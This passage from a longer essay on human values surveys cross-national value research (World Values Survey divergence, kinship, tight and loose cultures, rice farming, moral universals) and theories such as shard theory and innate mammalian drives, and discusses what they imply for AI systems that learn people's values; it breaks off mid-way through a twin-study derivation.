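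Four years is a short time to look for lasting change. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) used longer-running panels in five countries and let each person's answers follow a line that could slope up or down. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that this model was best for 297 of Lersch's 428 measures and the settled model was best for 112. But the changes were small, averaging 0.07 standard deviations over ten years.

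Adults do change, then, and the useful question is how much. Edelmann and colleagues measured this for 609 questions by comparing lasting change within people, *C*, with stable differences between people, *D*:

$$\omega = \frac{V(C)}{V(C)+V(D)}$$

Here *V* is the share of the variation in answers that each accounts for. The median *ω* was about 9%, and the highest was 26%. If a woman joins a panel at 60, everything that happened to her in the previous six decades counts towards the stable differences, so the remaining 91% or so at the median is not the share of their values that people form in childhood.

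These panels come from Australia, Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the United States. They are good evidence that adults in rich Western countries seldom make large, lasting changes to their values, even over a decade or two. This supports half of Inglehart's socialisation hypothesis, that values change little in adulthood. The panels do not show that material security in childhood determines what those adults value, or that adults' values are equally stable elsewhere.

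### Richer countries moving apart

The World Values Survey covers far more countries. Since 1981 its researchers have asked representative samples of adults about religion, politics, family and morality. The first seven waves, completed by 2022, included about 450,000 people in 105 countries, and each wave recruited new respondents.

The German political scientist Christian Welzel, who worked with Inglehart, developed Inglehart's ideas into a broader theory. He argues that wealth and security encourage "emancipative" values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group, and that these values in turn support democracy. If this holds everywhere, countries that reach similar levels of wealth should develop similar values.

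In 2024, researchers used answers from 406,185 people to test whether values were converging across the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice. They selected 40 questions asked in all seven waves, converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, and measured how far apart the countries' averages were in each wave. The countries had moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions.

The sharpest divergence concerned whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and whether obedience is an important quality in a child. The spread between countries increased as follows from the first wave to the last:

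| Question | Increase in spread |
|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 141% |
| Is prostitution justifiable? | 94% |
| Is euthanasia justifiable? | 61% |
| Is obedience important in a child? | 42% |

Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience. Between the first and most recent surveys in each country, the share of people who named it as an important quality fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. For some other values, Western countries changed while other countries stayed much the same.

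The researchers also found divergence among the 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, so the addition of countries in later waves cannot fully explain why values looked more varied. Values in these 33 countries were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the distance between them did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s, which suggests that the divergence slowed or stopped.

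Countries with similar incomes still tended to have similar values throughout the four decades. But being neighbours became a better predictor of similarity, and sharing the same religions also helped to predict it. In Europe, richer countries had more distinctive values, while in Asia and Africa the researchers found no significant link between income and distinctiveness.

The difference in values between Hong Kong and Canada is hard to explain by wealth alone. Income per person was about $25,000 in both in 2000 and about $50,000 by 2020. On the scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74, and Hong Kong's from 0.29 to 0.44. Both became more accepting as they became richer, but the gap between them grew by half.

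Other research on the same survey has emphasised that values are changing in a common direction. Welzel and a colleague reported in 2016 that emancipative values were spreading around the world, but faster in liberal democracies. A 2020 comparison of 18 countries also found a general shift towards the culture of rich Western societies. These findings do not necessarily contradict the evidence of divergence, because countries moving in the same direction still grow further apart if those ahead move faster.

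### Are the answers comparable?

Comparing average scores between countries requires a level of measurement invariance that Schwartz's questionnaire did not reach. Critics of Welzel's index of emancipative values similarly argue that the answers it combines correlate differently in different countries, so countries with equal scores may not hold equal values. Welzel and Inglehart reply that an index can still be valid if countries' scores correlate with other things, such as how democratic the countries are, in the way the theory predicts.

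That reply is reasonable if the aim is to explain why some countries are more democratic. It is less convincing if the aim is for an AI to learn what people in one country care about, because an index can predict democracy well and still combine answers that are barely related there. For example, a villager may accept divorce and reject abortion because her religion permits the first and forbids the second, and an average of her two answers would not show that religion explains both.

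The evidence of divergence is less vulnerable to this problem because it comes from separate questions and measures change. A translation that made "obedience" sound more appealing would raise Pakistan's figure in every wave, so it could not explain why the figure rose by 17 points while Australia's fell by 21. But a change in the translation, in what people understood by obedience, or in who took part could explain it.

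The percentages for spread need more caution. If nearly everyone in every country once gave homosexuality the lowest possible score, the country averages started close together. A later divergence would be real, but a large percentage increase would partly reflect that narrow starting point. The obedience question has a different limitation, because respondents may choose at most five qualities for children. Someone who drops obedience to make room for imagination has changed her ranking, but may care about obedience as much as before.

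### One process with different results

A shared process can produce divergence if it starts at different times. Suppose two countries follow the same rule, in which 60% of people who grow up in security endorse free expression, compared with 20% of people who do not. Each country replaces 2% of its adults every year, starting with the oldest. The first secure generation reaches adulthood in year 0 in the first country and in year 30 in the second:

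| Year | First country | Second country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 30 | 44% | 20% | 24 |
| 50 | 60% | 36% | 24 |
| 80 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

A survey covering the first 30 years would show the countries steadily diverging, and one covering the next 20 would show no further divergence. They would begin to converge only after year 50, even though the rule was the same throughout.

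Inglehart's defenders can use this argument to answer the evidence from Hong Kong. They told an earlier critic that Inglehart's theory does not predict that economic growth will change values immediately. Many older people in Hong Kong grew up much poorer than Canadians of the same age, even if their incomes are equal today. The researchers who found the divergence also acknowledge that countries such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar may not have been rich for long enough to become less religious.

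But they also suggest that wealth may have different effects in different places. Newly prosperous countries may use their wealth and influence to reaffirm their own traditions, and Arab countries may have come to use religion to distinguish themselves from the West. If so, the countries' values may never converge. Values could still develop through a common process, but its inputs would have to include income, religion, history and perhaps the kinship ties and threats that people live with.

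These explanations lead to different predictions about the young. If Hong Kong is merely behind, people who grew up there in security should resemble Canadians with similar childhoods more closely than their grandparents resembled Canadian grandparents. If wealth works differently there, the gap should persist among the young. National averages cannot settle this because they combine all ages, so researchers would need to compare cohorts by the conditions of their youth. Duch and Taylor's result gives reason to doubt that comparing economic conditions alone would be enough.

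The delay argument also needs a specific length of delay. Without one, a country whose values fail to change can't count as evidence against it, because that country may not have been secure for long enough. A value learner would need a version that specifies which childhood conditions matter, at what ages, and how strongly they affect each value.

The evidence on adults is more useful for now. If an American over 30 has said several times whether she is liberal or conservative, the average of her answers predicts her next one better than the latest answer alone. On an issue that has become a major public controversy, an AI should give more weight to what she said recently. To predict her country's values in 2050, it would also need to know what today's children will care about, and income alone is a poor guide to that. Hong Kong and Canada had about the same income per person in both 2000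 and 2020, but their acceptance of homosexuality differed by 20 points out of 100 in 2000 and by 30 points in 2020.

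## How kinship, threat and livelihood shape values

Since Hong Kong and Canada had similar incomes but different values, income alone cannot explain why values vary. This variation is the main obstacle to any universal account of human values. A defender can reply that the variation itself follows a rule, a reaction norm in which danger, family structure and the way people make a living shape what they come to care about:

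$$\text{values} = f(\text{conditions}, \text{history})$$

Here *conditions* are a community's present circumstances, *history* is what its ancestors lived through and passed on, and *f* is the same everywhere. Researchers have tried to estimate parts of *f*, mostly by comparing societies.

### Danger and strict norms

*Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand et al., 2011) proposed that societies under threat develop strict norms because people facing floods, invasion or hunger have to coordinate to survive. The paper calls a society "tight" if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and "loose" if its norms are weak and its tolerance high. Earlier anthropologists had noticed something similar in traditional societies. Farming peoples such as the Temne of Sierra Leone, who had to work together to grow their crops, raised children strictly, and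 the children conformed more than those of hunting and fishing peoples such as the Inuit.

To test the idea in modern nations, the researchers surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003. About half were university students. Participants rated six statements about their country, such as whether others strongly disapprove when someone acts inappropriately. Scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan. The researchers then compared the scores with records of past and present threats, adjusting for national income:

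| Threat | Correlation with tightness |
|---|---|
| Population density in 1500 | 0.77 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.61 |
| Food deprivation | 0.52 |
| Floods, cyclones and droughts | 0.47 |
| Territorial threats from neighbours, 1918–2001 | 0.41 |
| Historical prevalence of disease | 0.36 |

All six correlations go in the predicted direction, but the highest, 0.77, is less reliable than it looks. Its reported p-value is 0.01, and a correlation that high across 33 nations would have a far lower p-value, so it must come from only about a dozen nations.

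Some nations fit the theory badly. Norway is rich and thinly populated, yet it scored 9.5 for tightness, higher than China at 7.9. Israel scored 3.1, lower than the United States at 5.1, despite its wars with its neighbours.

Gelfand and colleagues acknowledge that their samples do not represent each nation and that cause and effect probably run in both directions. For example, an autocratic government might impose strict rules and also provoke its neighbours or let people go hungry. Respondents also described their country's norms rather than what they themselves cared about, so someone who reported strict norms might resent them. Tightness is therefore better understood as part of the environment in which people acquire values than as a value.

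People within a nation also disagreed a good deal about how strict it was. Differences between nations accounted for only 13% of the variation in individual answers.

### Tight families and the reach of morality

Enke (2019), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, argues that family structure affects whom people treat morally. In a large network of relatives, members can watch one another and punish cheats, so there is less need for moral rules that cover strangers. People in small, independent families have to cooperate with strangers, and it helps if they believe that the same rules apply to everyone.

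Enke measured kinship with the Ethnographic Atlas, a database describing how more than a thousand ethnic groups lived before industrialisation. His index is the share of four traits that a group has: people live in extended families, married couples live with the husband's or wife's group, people trace descent through only one parent's line, and clans live in their own neighbourhoods. A group with all but the last scores 0.75.

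Among 83 historical groups with data on loyalty, those at the top of the kinship tightness index valued loyalty to the local community more than those at the bottom, by over one standard deviation. The pattern continues among their descendants. Across 72 countries today, people trust family, neighbours and acquaintances more than strangers, foreigners and people of other religions, and this gap is 1.46 standard deviations larger at the top of the index than at the bottom. People in countries with loose ancestral kinship also give more weight to universal values such as fairness, relative to communal ones such as loyalty, and report more guilt relative to shame.

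Countries differ in many ways besides kinship, so Enke also compared people from different ethnic groups within the same country. The gap in trust shrank from 1.46 standard deviations to between 0.35 and 0.40. Much of that drop may come from the change in units, because a standard deviation is smaller among country averages than among individuals. If 13% of the variation in trust were between nations, as it was for answers about tightness, 1.46 standard deviations between countries would equal about 0.53 between individuals.

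Enke's strictest historical comparison paired ethnic groups living in the same modern country, no more than 500 kilometres apart. The group with tighter kinship was still more likely to have village-level institutions and less likely to believe in a god concerned with human morality. But the link between loose kinship and government above the village level disappeared.

Enke proposes that disease explains why kinship varies. Where travel exposes people to infection, they are safer dealing mainly with relatives nearby. Worldwide, groups whose environment was one standard deviation more favourable to malaria scored 0.12 higher on the kinship index, which runs from 0 to 1. When Enke adjusted for hunting and gathering and compared groups only within continents, the figure fell to 0.033. He warns that such comparisons remove some of the differences in disease that he wants to study. Still, much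 of the worldwide association comes from differences between continents, and these could reflect the many other ways in which, for example, Africa differs from Europe.

### The medieval Church and the European family

Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, argue that the Western Church (later the Roman Catholic Church) broke up Europe's clans. It ended polygamy and legal adoption, often required new couples to set up their own homes, and banned marriage between cousins, eventually as distant as sixth cousins. In their account, people then had to deal with non-relatives, and became more individualistic and more trusting of strangers.

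The researchers calculated how long each country's population had lived under these policies, allowing for migration since 1500. They compared this with 24 measures of psychology and behaviour, from survey answers to the parking tickets that United Nations diplomats left unpaid in New York. Across countries, another 500 years under the Western Church was associated with a difference of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations in four survey measures. For example, people placed less importance on tradition and had more trust in outsiders relative to insiders.

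Obedience, the value on which the invented village and the city differ, was an exception, because exposure to the Church had no clear relationship with how many people thought it important in a child. But countries that scored one standard deviation higher on the researchers' index of kinship had about three percentage points more people who named obedience.

Schulz and colleagues accept that there is no decisive natural experiment in the historical record, so they looked for the same relationships within countries. In Italy, provinces with twice the rate of cousin marriage collected about 8 fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people, where the average was 28. The relationship held after adjusting for schooling and for the old boundary between north and south.

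It is harder to establish whether the Church's marriage rules came before loose kinship. Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, point out that the measure of exposure to the Church counts only years in which a country's leaders had adopted those rules. If leaders were more willing to adopt them where families were already loose, then loose kinship helped to spread the rules, even if the rules also loosened kinship. Reconstructions from languages and genes suggest that monogamy was common in Europe thousands of years before the Church existed. Historians writing for the American Historical Association call the account a linear story, and note that it adopts the anthropologist Jack Goody's claim that the Church weakened kinship by redirecting property from families to itself.

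### Rice and wheat

Studies of livelihood can sometimes come closer to an experiment. According to the introduction of *Relationship between rice farming and polygenic scores potentially linked to agriculture in China*, traditional paddy rice took about twice as many hours of work as wheat. Rice also grows best in standing water, so neighbours had to share irrigation and sometimes flood and drain their fields at the same time. Under the "rice theory", this dependence on one another made rice-growing cultures more collectivistic. The theory is hard to confirm by comparing regions, because rice regions are also warmer and have their own histories.

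In *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, Talhelm and Dong (2024) compared people whom the Chinese government had assigned to two nearly identical state farms, one growing rice and the other wheat. The assignment was close to random, so people had not chosen a crop to suit their character. The rice farmers were less individualistic and showed more loyalty to a friend over a stranger. They also thought more relationally, which psychologists often test by asking whether, say, a rabbit goes better with a carrot or a dog. Choosing the carrot is relational because rabbits eat carrots, whereas choosing the dog puts two animals together.

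This is better evidence of cause than any correlation between countries, and Talhelm and Dong conclude that such differences can form within one generation. But they compared only two farms. If the rice farm's manager happened to reward loyalty, the researchers could not separate his influence from that of the rice, however many farmers they interviewed. A comparison of a dozen pairs of farms would be much more convincing.

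### What every society praises

Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse argue that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Their theory, morality-as-cooperation, predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess.

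*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) tested this using ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies. It coded each moral judgment of the seven behaviours as positive or negative, and 961 of the 962 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he was not intimidated by others.

Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the search to 256 societies in *Moral universals* (2024). They compiled a dictionary of words related to each of the seven behaviours and used software to count them in ethnographic texts about morality. Most of the seven again appeared in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and livelihood. Counting words shows less about approval than having people read and code the texts, because a word such as "theft" can appear in a passage whether people condemn stealing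 or admire it.

The near-unanimity in the first study is impressive, but it shows only that people rarely condemn these seven behaviours. It doesn't show that every society cares about all of them, because a behaviour that an ethnographer never mentioned did not count against the theory.

We also can't tell from praise how much weight people give a norm. One measure that Schulz and colleagues used was whether people think someone should lie in court to protect a friend who killed a pedestrian by driving recklessly. People in two countries may all praise loyalty and honesty but disagree about the lie, because they disagree about which matters more.

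Societies can also apply the same norm to different people. In the norm "help your group", the group may be an extended family in a village and all fellow citizens in a city. Enke's data on trust show that societies can differ widely on this, even if all of them praise helpfulness. Similarly, a man whom one village honours for bravery may have killed people from the next village.

### Why neighbours are not separate evidence

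Comparisons between societies also have a statistical weakness, because the societies may not be independent of each other. Suppose one devout people settled ten valleys, planted rice in each and taught their children to pray. A researcher who visited later would find rice and devotion together ten times, but the combination arose only once. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. *Neighbours and relatives* re-examines correlations that researchers had interpreted as causal, and finds that similarity between neighbouring cultures can often explain them.

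A simple formula shows how much evidence can disappear. If *n* villages share the same climate, and their values also resemble each other for other reasons, with a correlation of *ρ*, then for estimating the effect of climate they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent villages. With ten villages and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 ÷ 5.5, or fewer than two. In Enke's data, an ethnic group's kinship score correlated at 0.66 with the average score of groups within 500 kilometres.

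Enke and Schulz both knew about this problem. Enke grouped 1,246 peoples into 117 clusters by language when he calculated how uncertain his results on disease were. Schulz and colleagues used the econometrician Timothy Conley's correction for spatial proximity, and most of their results held after the correction.

Later work by Kelly and Conley gives reason to ask for stricter tests. In *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly (2019) examined 27 studies from leading journals that trace modern outcomes to the distant past. He replaced the main historical variable with artificial noise that, like real geographic data, takes similar values in neighbouring places. In most of the studies, the noise often fitted the data better than the historical variable did. According to the slides *Understanding persistence* (2020), 6 of 25 such studies reported results that had about a one in ten million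 chance of arising randomly, which may be "too good to be true". In a paper with the same title as Kelly's, Conley and Kelly (2025) turned the noise comparison into a formal placebo test that other researchers can apply.

These papers do not show that any particular result about kinship is false. Passmore and Watts came closer to a direct test by reanalysing the Church data with a family tree of languages to account for shared ancestry. Without the tree, they estimated that each century under the Western Church lowered a country's score for intensive kinship by about 0.23 standard deviations, close to the 0.24 that Schulz and colleagues had reported. With the tree, the estimate was 0.06 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.10).

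After the adjustment, about a quarter of the effect remained. The language tree was coarse, because a program built it by comparing the words for 40 concepts. The adjustment may also remove too much. If the Church changed family life among all speakers of related languages, the adjustment would remove part of that change along with the effect of shared ancestry. The Church's effect on kinship is probably smaller than the original figure, but it is hard to say by how much.

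Another kind of replication checks the calculations. Degroot, Gobbi and colleagues did this in *A Comment on "Kin Networks and Institutional Development"* for a related study in which Schulz linked the Church's marriage rules to democracy. They reproduced the results and found only minor coding errors. However, the calculations can be correct even if an analysis wrongly treats related populations as independent cases.

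### Evoked and transmitted culture

Even a real link between conditions and values can arise in two ways. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides call a cultural difference "evoked" if it comes from universal psychological mechanisms responding differently to different conditions, and "transmitted" if people acquire it from others, as they acquire a language. If danger makes anyone more inclined to value obedience, villagers would value it because of the cliffs, even if nobody had taught them to. But they may instead value it because their parents did, as the experiments on children's sharing suggest happens with local norms.

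Studying the children of immigrants can separate values evoked by local conditions from values passed between generations. If the differences were entirely evoked, people who grew up in the same city should have similar values wherever their parents came from. Schulz and colleagues studied adults born in Europe to immigrant parents and compared those living in the same country. An additional thousand years of Church influence in the mother's country of origin was associated with differences of 0.16 to 0.29 standard deviations in individualism, conformity, trust and belief in other people's fairness. These people had not grown up in their mothers' countries, so something must have passed between generations.

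The differences are small for individuals. Suppose a value learner had to predict which of two such people was more individualistic, given only that their mothers' countries differed by a thousand years of Church influence. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations would make its prediction correct about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The Chinese farms show that differences can also form quickly. The study cannot show whether rice growing evoked collectivism in each farmer separately or the farmers worked out new norms together and taught them to one another. It does suggest that ancestry alone is a poor guide to the values of people whose work has changed.

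A simple model combines both influences:

$$V_{t+1} = \rho V_t + (1-\rho) f(C_t)$$

Here *V*<sub>t</sub> is the share of generation *t* that values obedience highly, *C*<sub>t</sub> is the conditions the next generation grows up in, and *ρ* now measures how much that next generation's values come from its parents. Values are entirely evoked when *ρ* is 0 and entirely transmitted when it is 1.

Imagine that the hill villagers all move to the city. In the village 80% valued obedience highly, city conditions alone would produce 30%, and *ρ* is 0.7:

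| Generation | Share who value obedience highly |
|---|---|
| Those who moved | 80% |
| Their children | 65% |
| Their grandchildren | 55% |
| Their great-grandchildren | 47% |

The norm persists for generations after the family leaves the cliffs. An AI that based its prediction only on the family's present surroundings would predict 30% for the children, one that used only where they came from would predict 80%, and both would be badly wrong. This delay differs from the one in Inglehart's theory, where people keep the values of their own youth, because these children never lived under the conditions that produced the norm.

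### Can the rule predict anything new?

A defender of *f* can use history to explain away almost any failure. If Norway is stricter than *f* predicts for such a safe place, perhaps Norwegians' ancestors faced hard winters. If Israel is looser than *f* predicts, perhaps its immigrants brought looser norms. These explanations may be true, but if researchers can choose the relevant history after seeing the result, no result could show that *f* is wrong, and a value learner could not use it to predict anything.

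One remedy is to fix the list of conditions and historical facts in advance, fit the rule in some societies, and predict the values of others. The societies held back should come from a separate region, because a model fitted to nine of ten neighbouring rice valleys can predict the tenth from their similarity alone, without capturing any effect of rice farming. Enke's result for malaria gives some idea of the risk, since a rule based on the worldwide association would predict differences in kinship within a continent more than three times as large as those he found.

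The relationship between kinship and religious belief may also have reversed over time. Before industrialisation, groups with tight kinship were less likely to believe in a god who cares about morality, but today their descendants are more likely than others to believe in hell. Enke's explanation is that religion helped loose-kinship societies develop universal values and became less necessary once people had absorbed them. He treats the modern result as tentative because Christianity and Islam have spread so widely that few independent cases remain. If the reversal is real, an AI that had learned the relationship from the Ethnographic Atlas would get its direction wrong today.

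Economic conditions changed in a similar way. Enke found that before the Industrial Revolution, tight kinship had almost no relationship with population density, his proxy for early economic development. Afterwards, he found a strongly negative relationship between tight kinship and development. No one could have learned this from the older data, because none of the societies in them had factories. The same problem will arise whenever people live under conditions none of their ancestors experienced, such as in a malarial region where a vaccine has made travel safe.

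Some parts of *f* still look real. Kinship is related to whom people trust, both across countries and across ethnic groups within the same country. The farm study suggests that livelihood can affect loyalty, although it needs to be repeated elsewhere. If a value learner had no other information about a community, it would do better to use these findings than to assume that everyone there resembles an American student.

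An AI learning a person's values should give little weight to national predictors such as kinship, threat and livelihood once that person begins to express their own values. Suppose a rule based on these factors predicted every country's average perfectly. If 13% of the variation lies between nations, as it did for tightness, the typical error in guessing one person's answer would fall by only about 7%. The AI would have to learn about the person to reduce the remaining error.

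## Innate drives and learned values

Kinship, threat and livelihood may help predict a community's values, but they do not explain how a brain comes to care about anything. Several alignment researchers have proposed explanations in which people everywhere share the process that produces values but end up with different values because they live different lives. The researchers disagree about how much of the process is inborn, and about whether rewarding experiences, other people's approval or language matters most.

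### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, introduced it as a view of alignment that focuses on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits start out more or less random. They also assume that the brain then learns by predicting what it will sense next, which gradually produces a model of the world, and by strengthening the thoughts and actions that led to reward.

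Their main example is a baby who comes to want juice:

1. Sugar touches the baby's tongue, and inborn circuitry produces a reward. The circuitry reacts to sweetness and contains nothing about juice, pouches or kitchens.
2. The brain strengthens whatever was active shortly before the reward, which researchers call credit assignment. If the baby saw a pouch and grabbed it, she becomes more likely to grab the next pouch she sees.
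3. After many such rewards, the baby has a "shard", a set of learned influences on her decisions that becomes active when she sees or thinks about juice. As her model of the world improves, the shard also prompts her to turn around for a pouch behind her, or to look where she last saw one.
4. Once she can imagine the results of her actions, the shard favours plans that she expects to end in juice. She wants the juice and not the reward signal, because her thoughts were about juice when the reward strengthened them.
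5. An older child has many shards, which compete and compromise over what to do. Some also affect which situations she gets into. If she cares about her health, she may walk home by a route that avoids the sweet shop, because she knows what will happen if she sees the sweets.

The same steps could produce social values. In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a person's reward circuitry responds when a friend smiles. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. People in the hill village and the city smile at different things, so identical reward circuitry could produce different values in the two places.

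The competition in the last step can be written as a sum. If *a*<sub>i</sub>(*c*) is how active shard *i* is in context *c*, and *b*<sub>i</sub>(*p*) is how strongly it favours plan *p*, then the plan's total support is

$$S(p \mid c) = \sum_i a_i(c)\,b_i(p)$$

Suppose a girl can drink the last pouch of juice or save it for a friend. Her juice shard supports drinking it with a strength of 2, and her friendship shard supports saving it with a strength of 3. When the friend is beside her, both shards are fully active and she saves the juice. When the friend is away, the friendship shard is only 30% active, and saving the juice scores 0.9, so she drinks it. The formula is only an illustration, since Pope and Turner described the process in words.

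Neuroscientists have found something like this competition in the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Different regions of its brain specialise in fleeing, tracking prey or clinging to a rock, and a structure called the striatum gives control of the muscles to whichever region sends the strongest signal. This makes competition a plausible way for a brain to decide, but it does not show that experience creates the competitors.

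Pope and Turner define values as contextual influences on decisions, which is broader than the usual meaning. A juice shard that is active only near juice produces something closer to a preference. That preference would be a value in the ordinary sense only if it guided choices across many situations, as a friendship shard might.

*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, says the programme aims to explain the systematic relationships between patterns of reward and the values learners acquire. If researchers could state those relationships precisely, an AI could in principle calculate someone's values from a record of what had rewarded them. They can't yet say how many rewards it takes to form a shard, how far its influence spreads, or which of two conflicting shards will determine what someone does.

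### Can genes encode a value?

Shard theory requires the inborn part of motivation to be crude. The main argument for this comes from Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. It has four premises:

1. People learn concepts such as death, family and cheating during their lives.
2. Which neurons will encode a concept, and how, is not predictable before the person has learned it.
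3. To make people fear death directly, genes would have to build a circuit that becomes active when a person thinks about death and stays inactive otherwise.
4. Such a circuit would need a connection to the neurons that encode the concept, and genes cannot specify that connection without a predictable place to put it.

Genes therefore probably don't attach fear or reward directly to the thought of death, or to most other abstract thoughts. Turner compares the problem to that of an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't write code that counts the trees the AI believes exist, because nobody knows where in the network the concept of a tree will form.

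Signals from the senses are an exception, because they arrive at predictable places. Genes could build a circuit that uses signals from nerve cells in the eye to detect cute faces and produce a reward. A commenter on the essay points out that genes could also make the visual system pay extra attention to snake-like shapes. Children would then learn to fear snakes easily, even if no gene encoded the fear.

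The second premise is the most open to doubt, because everyone's brain may learn to detect edges, then shapes, then people, and store each in roughly the same place. Turner replies that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so a circuit wired to the usual place would miss their concept of a person. Yet they care about others as sighted people do. This is a good argument against a detector with a fixed location, though other designs are possible. Turner first put the chance that evolution had produced a detector below 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3%.

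Some commenters argue that evolution solved the problem with rough substitutes. A newly hatched chick instinctively follows large moving things nearby. These are nearly always its parents, so it learns to recognise them and follows them from then on. If a human or a glider is there instead, the chick may follow that. Genes can therefore guide an animal towards a learned concept without locating the concept in its brain, as long as its early surroundings are normal.

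Another commenter points out that animals were regulating hunger, reproduction and their responses to danger long before they had a cortex. The newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting the body's internal signals, so a learned thought about an armed stranger becomes linked to the old circuits for fear. Turner accepts that the essay should have discussed this, but asks for evidence that the old circuits give genes access to abstract ideas.

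These positions overlap, since Turner and Pope both accept that genes can steer learning through the senses and interpret the chick that way. The dispute is about how precisely genes can steer it. The commenter who defends rough substitutes suggests that they could produce even jealousy, by first attaching attraction to a person and then detecting signs of that person's interest in someone else. Turner doubts that anyone has found a substitute reliable enough to explain why people everywhere want to punish cheats.

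Genes alone would not explain why cultures resemble each other. A chick follows its parents because of an inborn tendency and because its parents are usually there when it hatches. Similarly, people everywhere may value their families because nearly all babies have faces, voices and warm hands around them. An AI with the same reward circuitry as humans could learn different values if it were trained without those surroundings.

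### Seven drives that mammals share

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) suggest a more detailed list of what is inborn. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Care is animals' tenderness toward their young, and panic or grief is the pain of separation. Most of the circuits for these systems lie deep in the brain, below the neocortex, which differs much more between species.

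Sarma and Hay propose using the seven systems as a value learner's prior, so that it could learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. In their example, a household robot cooks the family's pet because it has correctly inferred that the animal is nutritious. A robot whose prior included the human tendency to form bonds of care might check for signs of such a bond before cooking the animal. It would still have to learn which animals this family eats, and Sarma and Hay note that on a farm the same animal can be both companion and food.

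They also hope that some conflicts between cultures are less deep than they appear. For example, if one friend suggests an Indian restaurant because she wants spicy food, and another suggests an Italian one because he wants noodles, a Thai restaurant would suit both. Similarly, a mother in the hill village who teaches her son to obey and a mother in the city who teaches hers to argue may both be acting out of care, preparing their sons for the lives they are likely to lead.

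But this doesn't settle what either boy should value. If the village mother also believes that God commands obedience, showing her a safer way to raise children would not change her mind. The seven systems also conflict within one person. Fear may make her son want to stay at home while play and seeking make him want to explore, and nothing in the list determines how much weight each should have. Sarma and Hay leave much of this to culture and cognition, where most of the variation described earlier also lies.

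### Sympathy and approval

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI systems that might learn as the brain does, agrees that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. He asks how inborn circuits elsewhere in the brain can nevertheless reward thoughts about someone else's feelings.

Byrnes's account starts with crude detectors for faces, voices, human ways of walking and soft touch, which respond when a person is nearby. The brain learns to predict these responses, so the thought of an absent friend can eventually have a similar effect. He proposes that two kinds of reward build on this. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to think that another person feels good and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval reward makes it pleasant to think that another person feels good about us.

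Because the detectors are crude, sympathy can extend too far or not far enough. People may feel sorry for a teddy bear, or ignore a stranger whose suffering is unpleasant to think about. Some care about the feelings of flies and others don't, and a person may start to care about bees because their friends do. The capacity for sympathy could therefore be universal even though Enke found that societies differ in how far they extend trust and moral concern beyond the family.

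Approval reward also works without a real audience. Someone tempted to lie may imagine how Jesus or a cartoon hero would judge them. Byrnes uses this to explain pride, conscience and the desire for status. He doubts that genes could make status itself an inborn goal, since it is as abstract as death or cheating. In his view, status-seeking, avoiding blame and following norms are separate results of the same reward.

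He describes two ways in which approval could give a person a new value, such as pride in knowing about wine. A man's friends may admire such knowledge, so he acquires it and enjoys their approval. Or he may love the taste of wine, which leads him to admire people who know about it, and then to be proud of becoming one of them. Most people probably combine the two. In the first case, values depend on the people someone spends time with, while in the second, temperament has more influence.

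This account fits the experiments on children's sharing fairly well. Approval reward would explain why children everywhere have the readiness that norm psychology describes but follow different norms, because a child in Pune and a child in Berlin seek approval from different people. However, Byrnes still regards the circuit as a hypothesis. He built the theory from general principles of neuroscience and then showed that it makes sense of everyday life, and many other theories would also predict that people enjoy praise.

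### What twins show

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that shard theory treats the newborn mind as too much of a blank slate. In *The heritability of human values*, he argues that genes influence many values that seem to come from upbringing. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, which found an average heritability of 0.49, and reports a heritability of about 40% for political values.

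Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences between them. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have nearly all their genes in common, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest model, twins resemble each other because of their genes (*h*²) and because of the surroundings they share (*C*):

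$$r_{MZ} = h^2 + C \qquad r_{DZ} = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + C$$

Here *r*<sub>MZ</sub> is the correlation between identical twins and *r*<sub>DZ</sub> is the correlation between fraternal twins. Subtracting the second equation from the first and doubling the result gives

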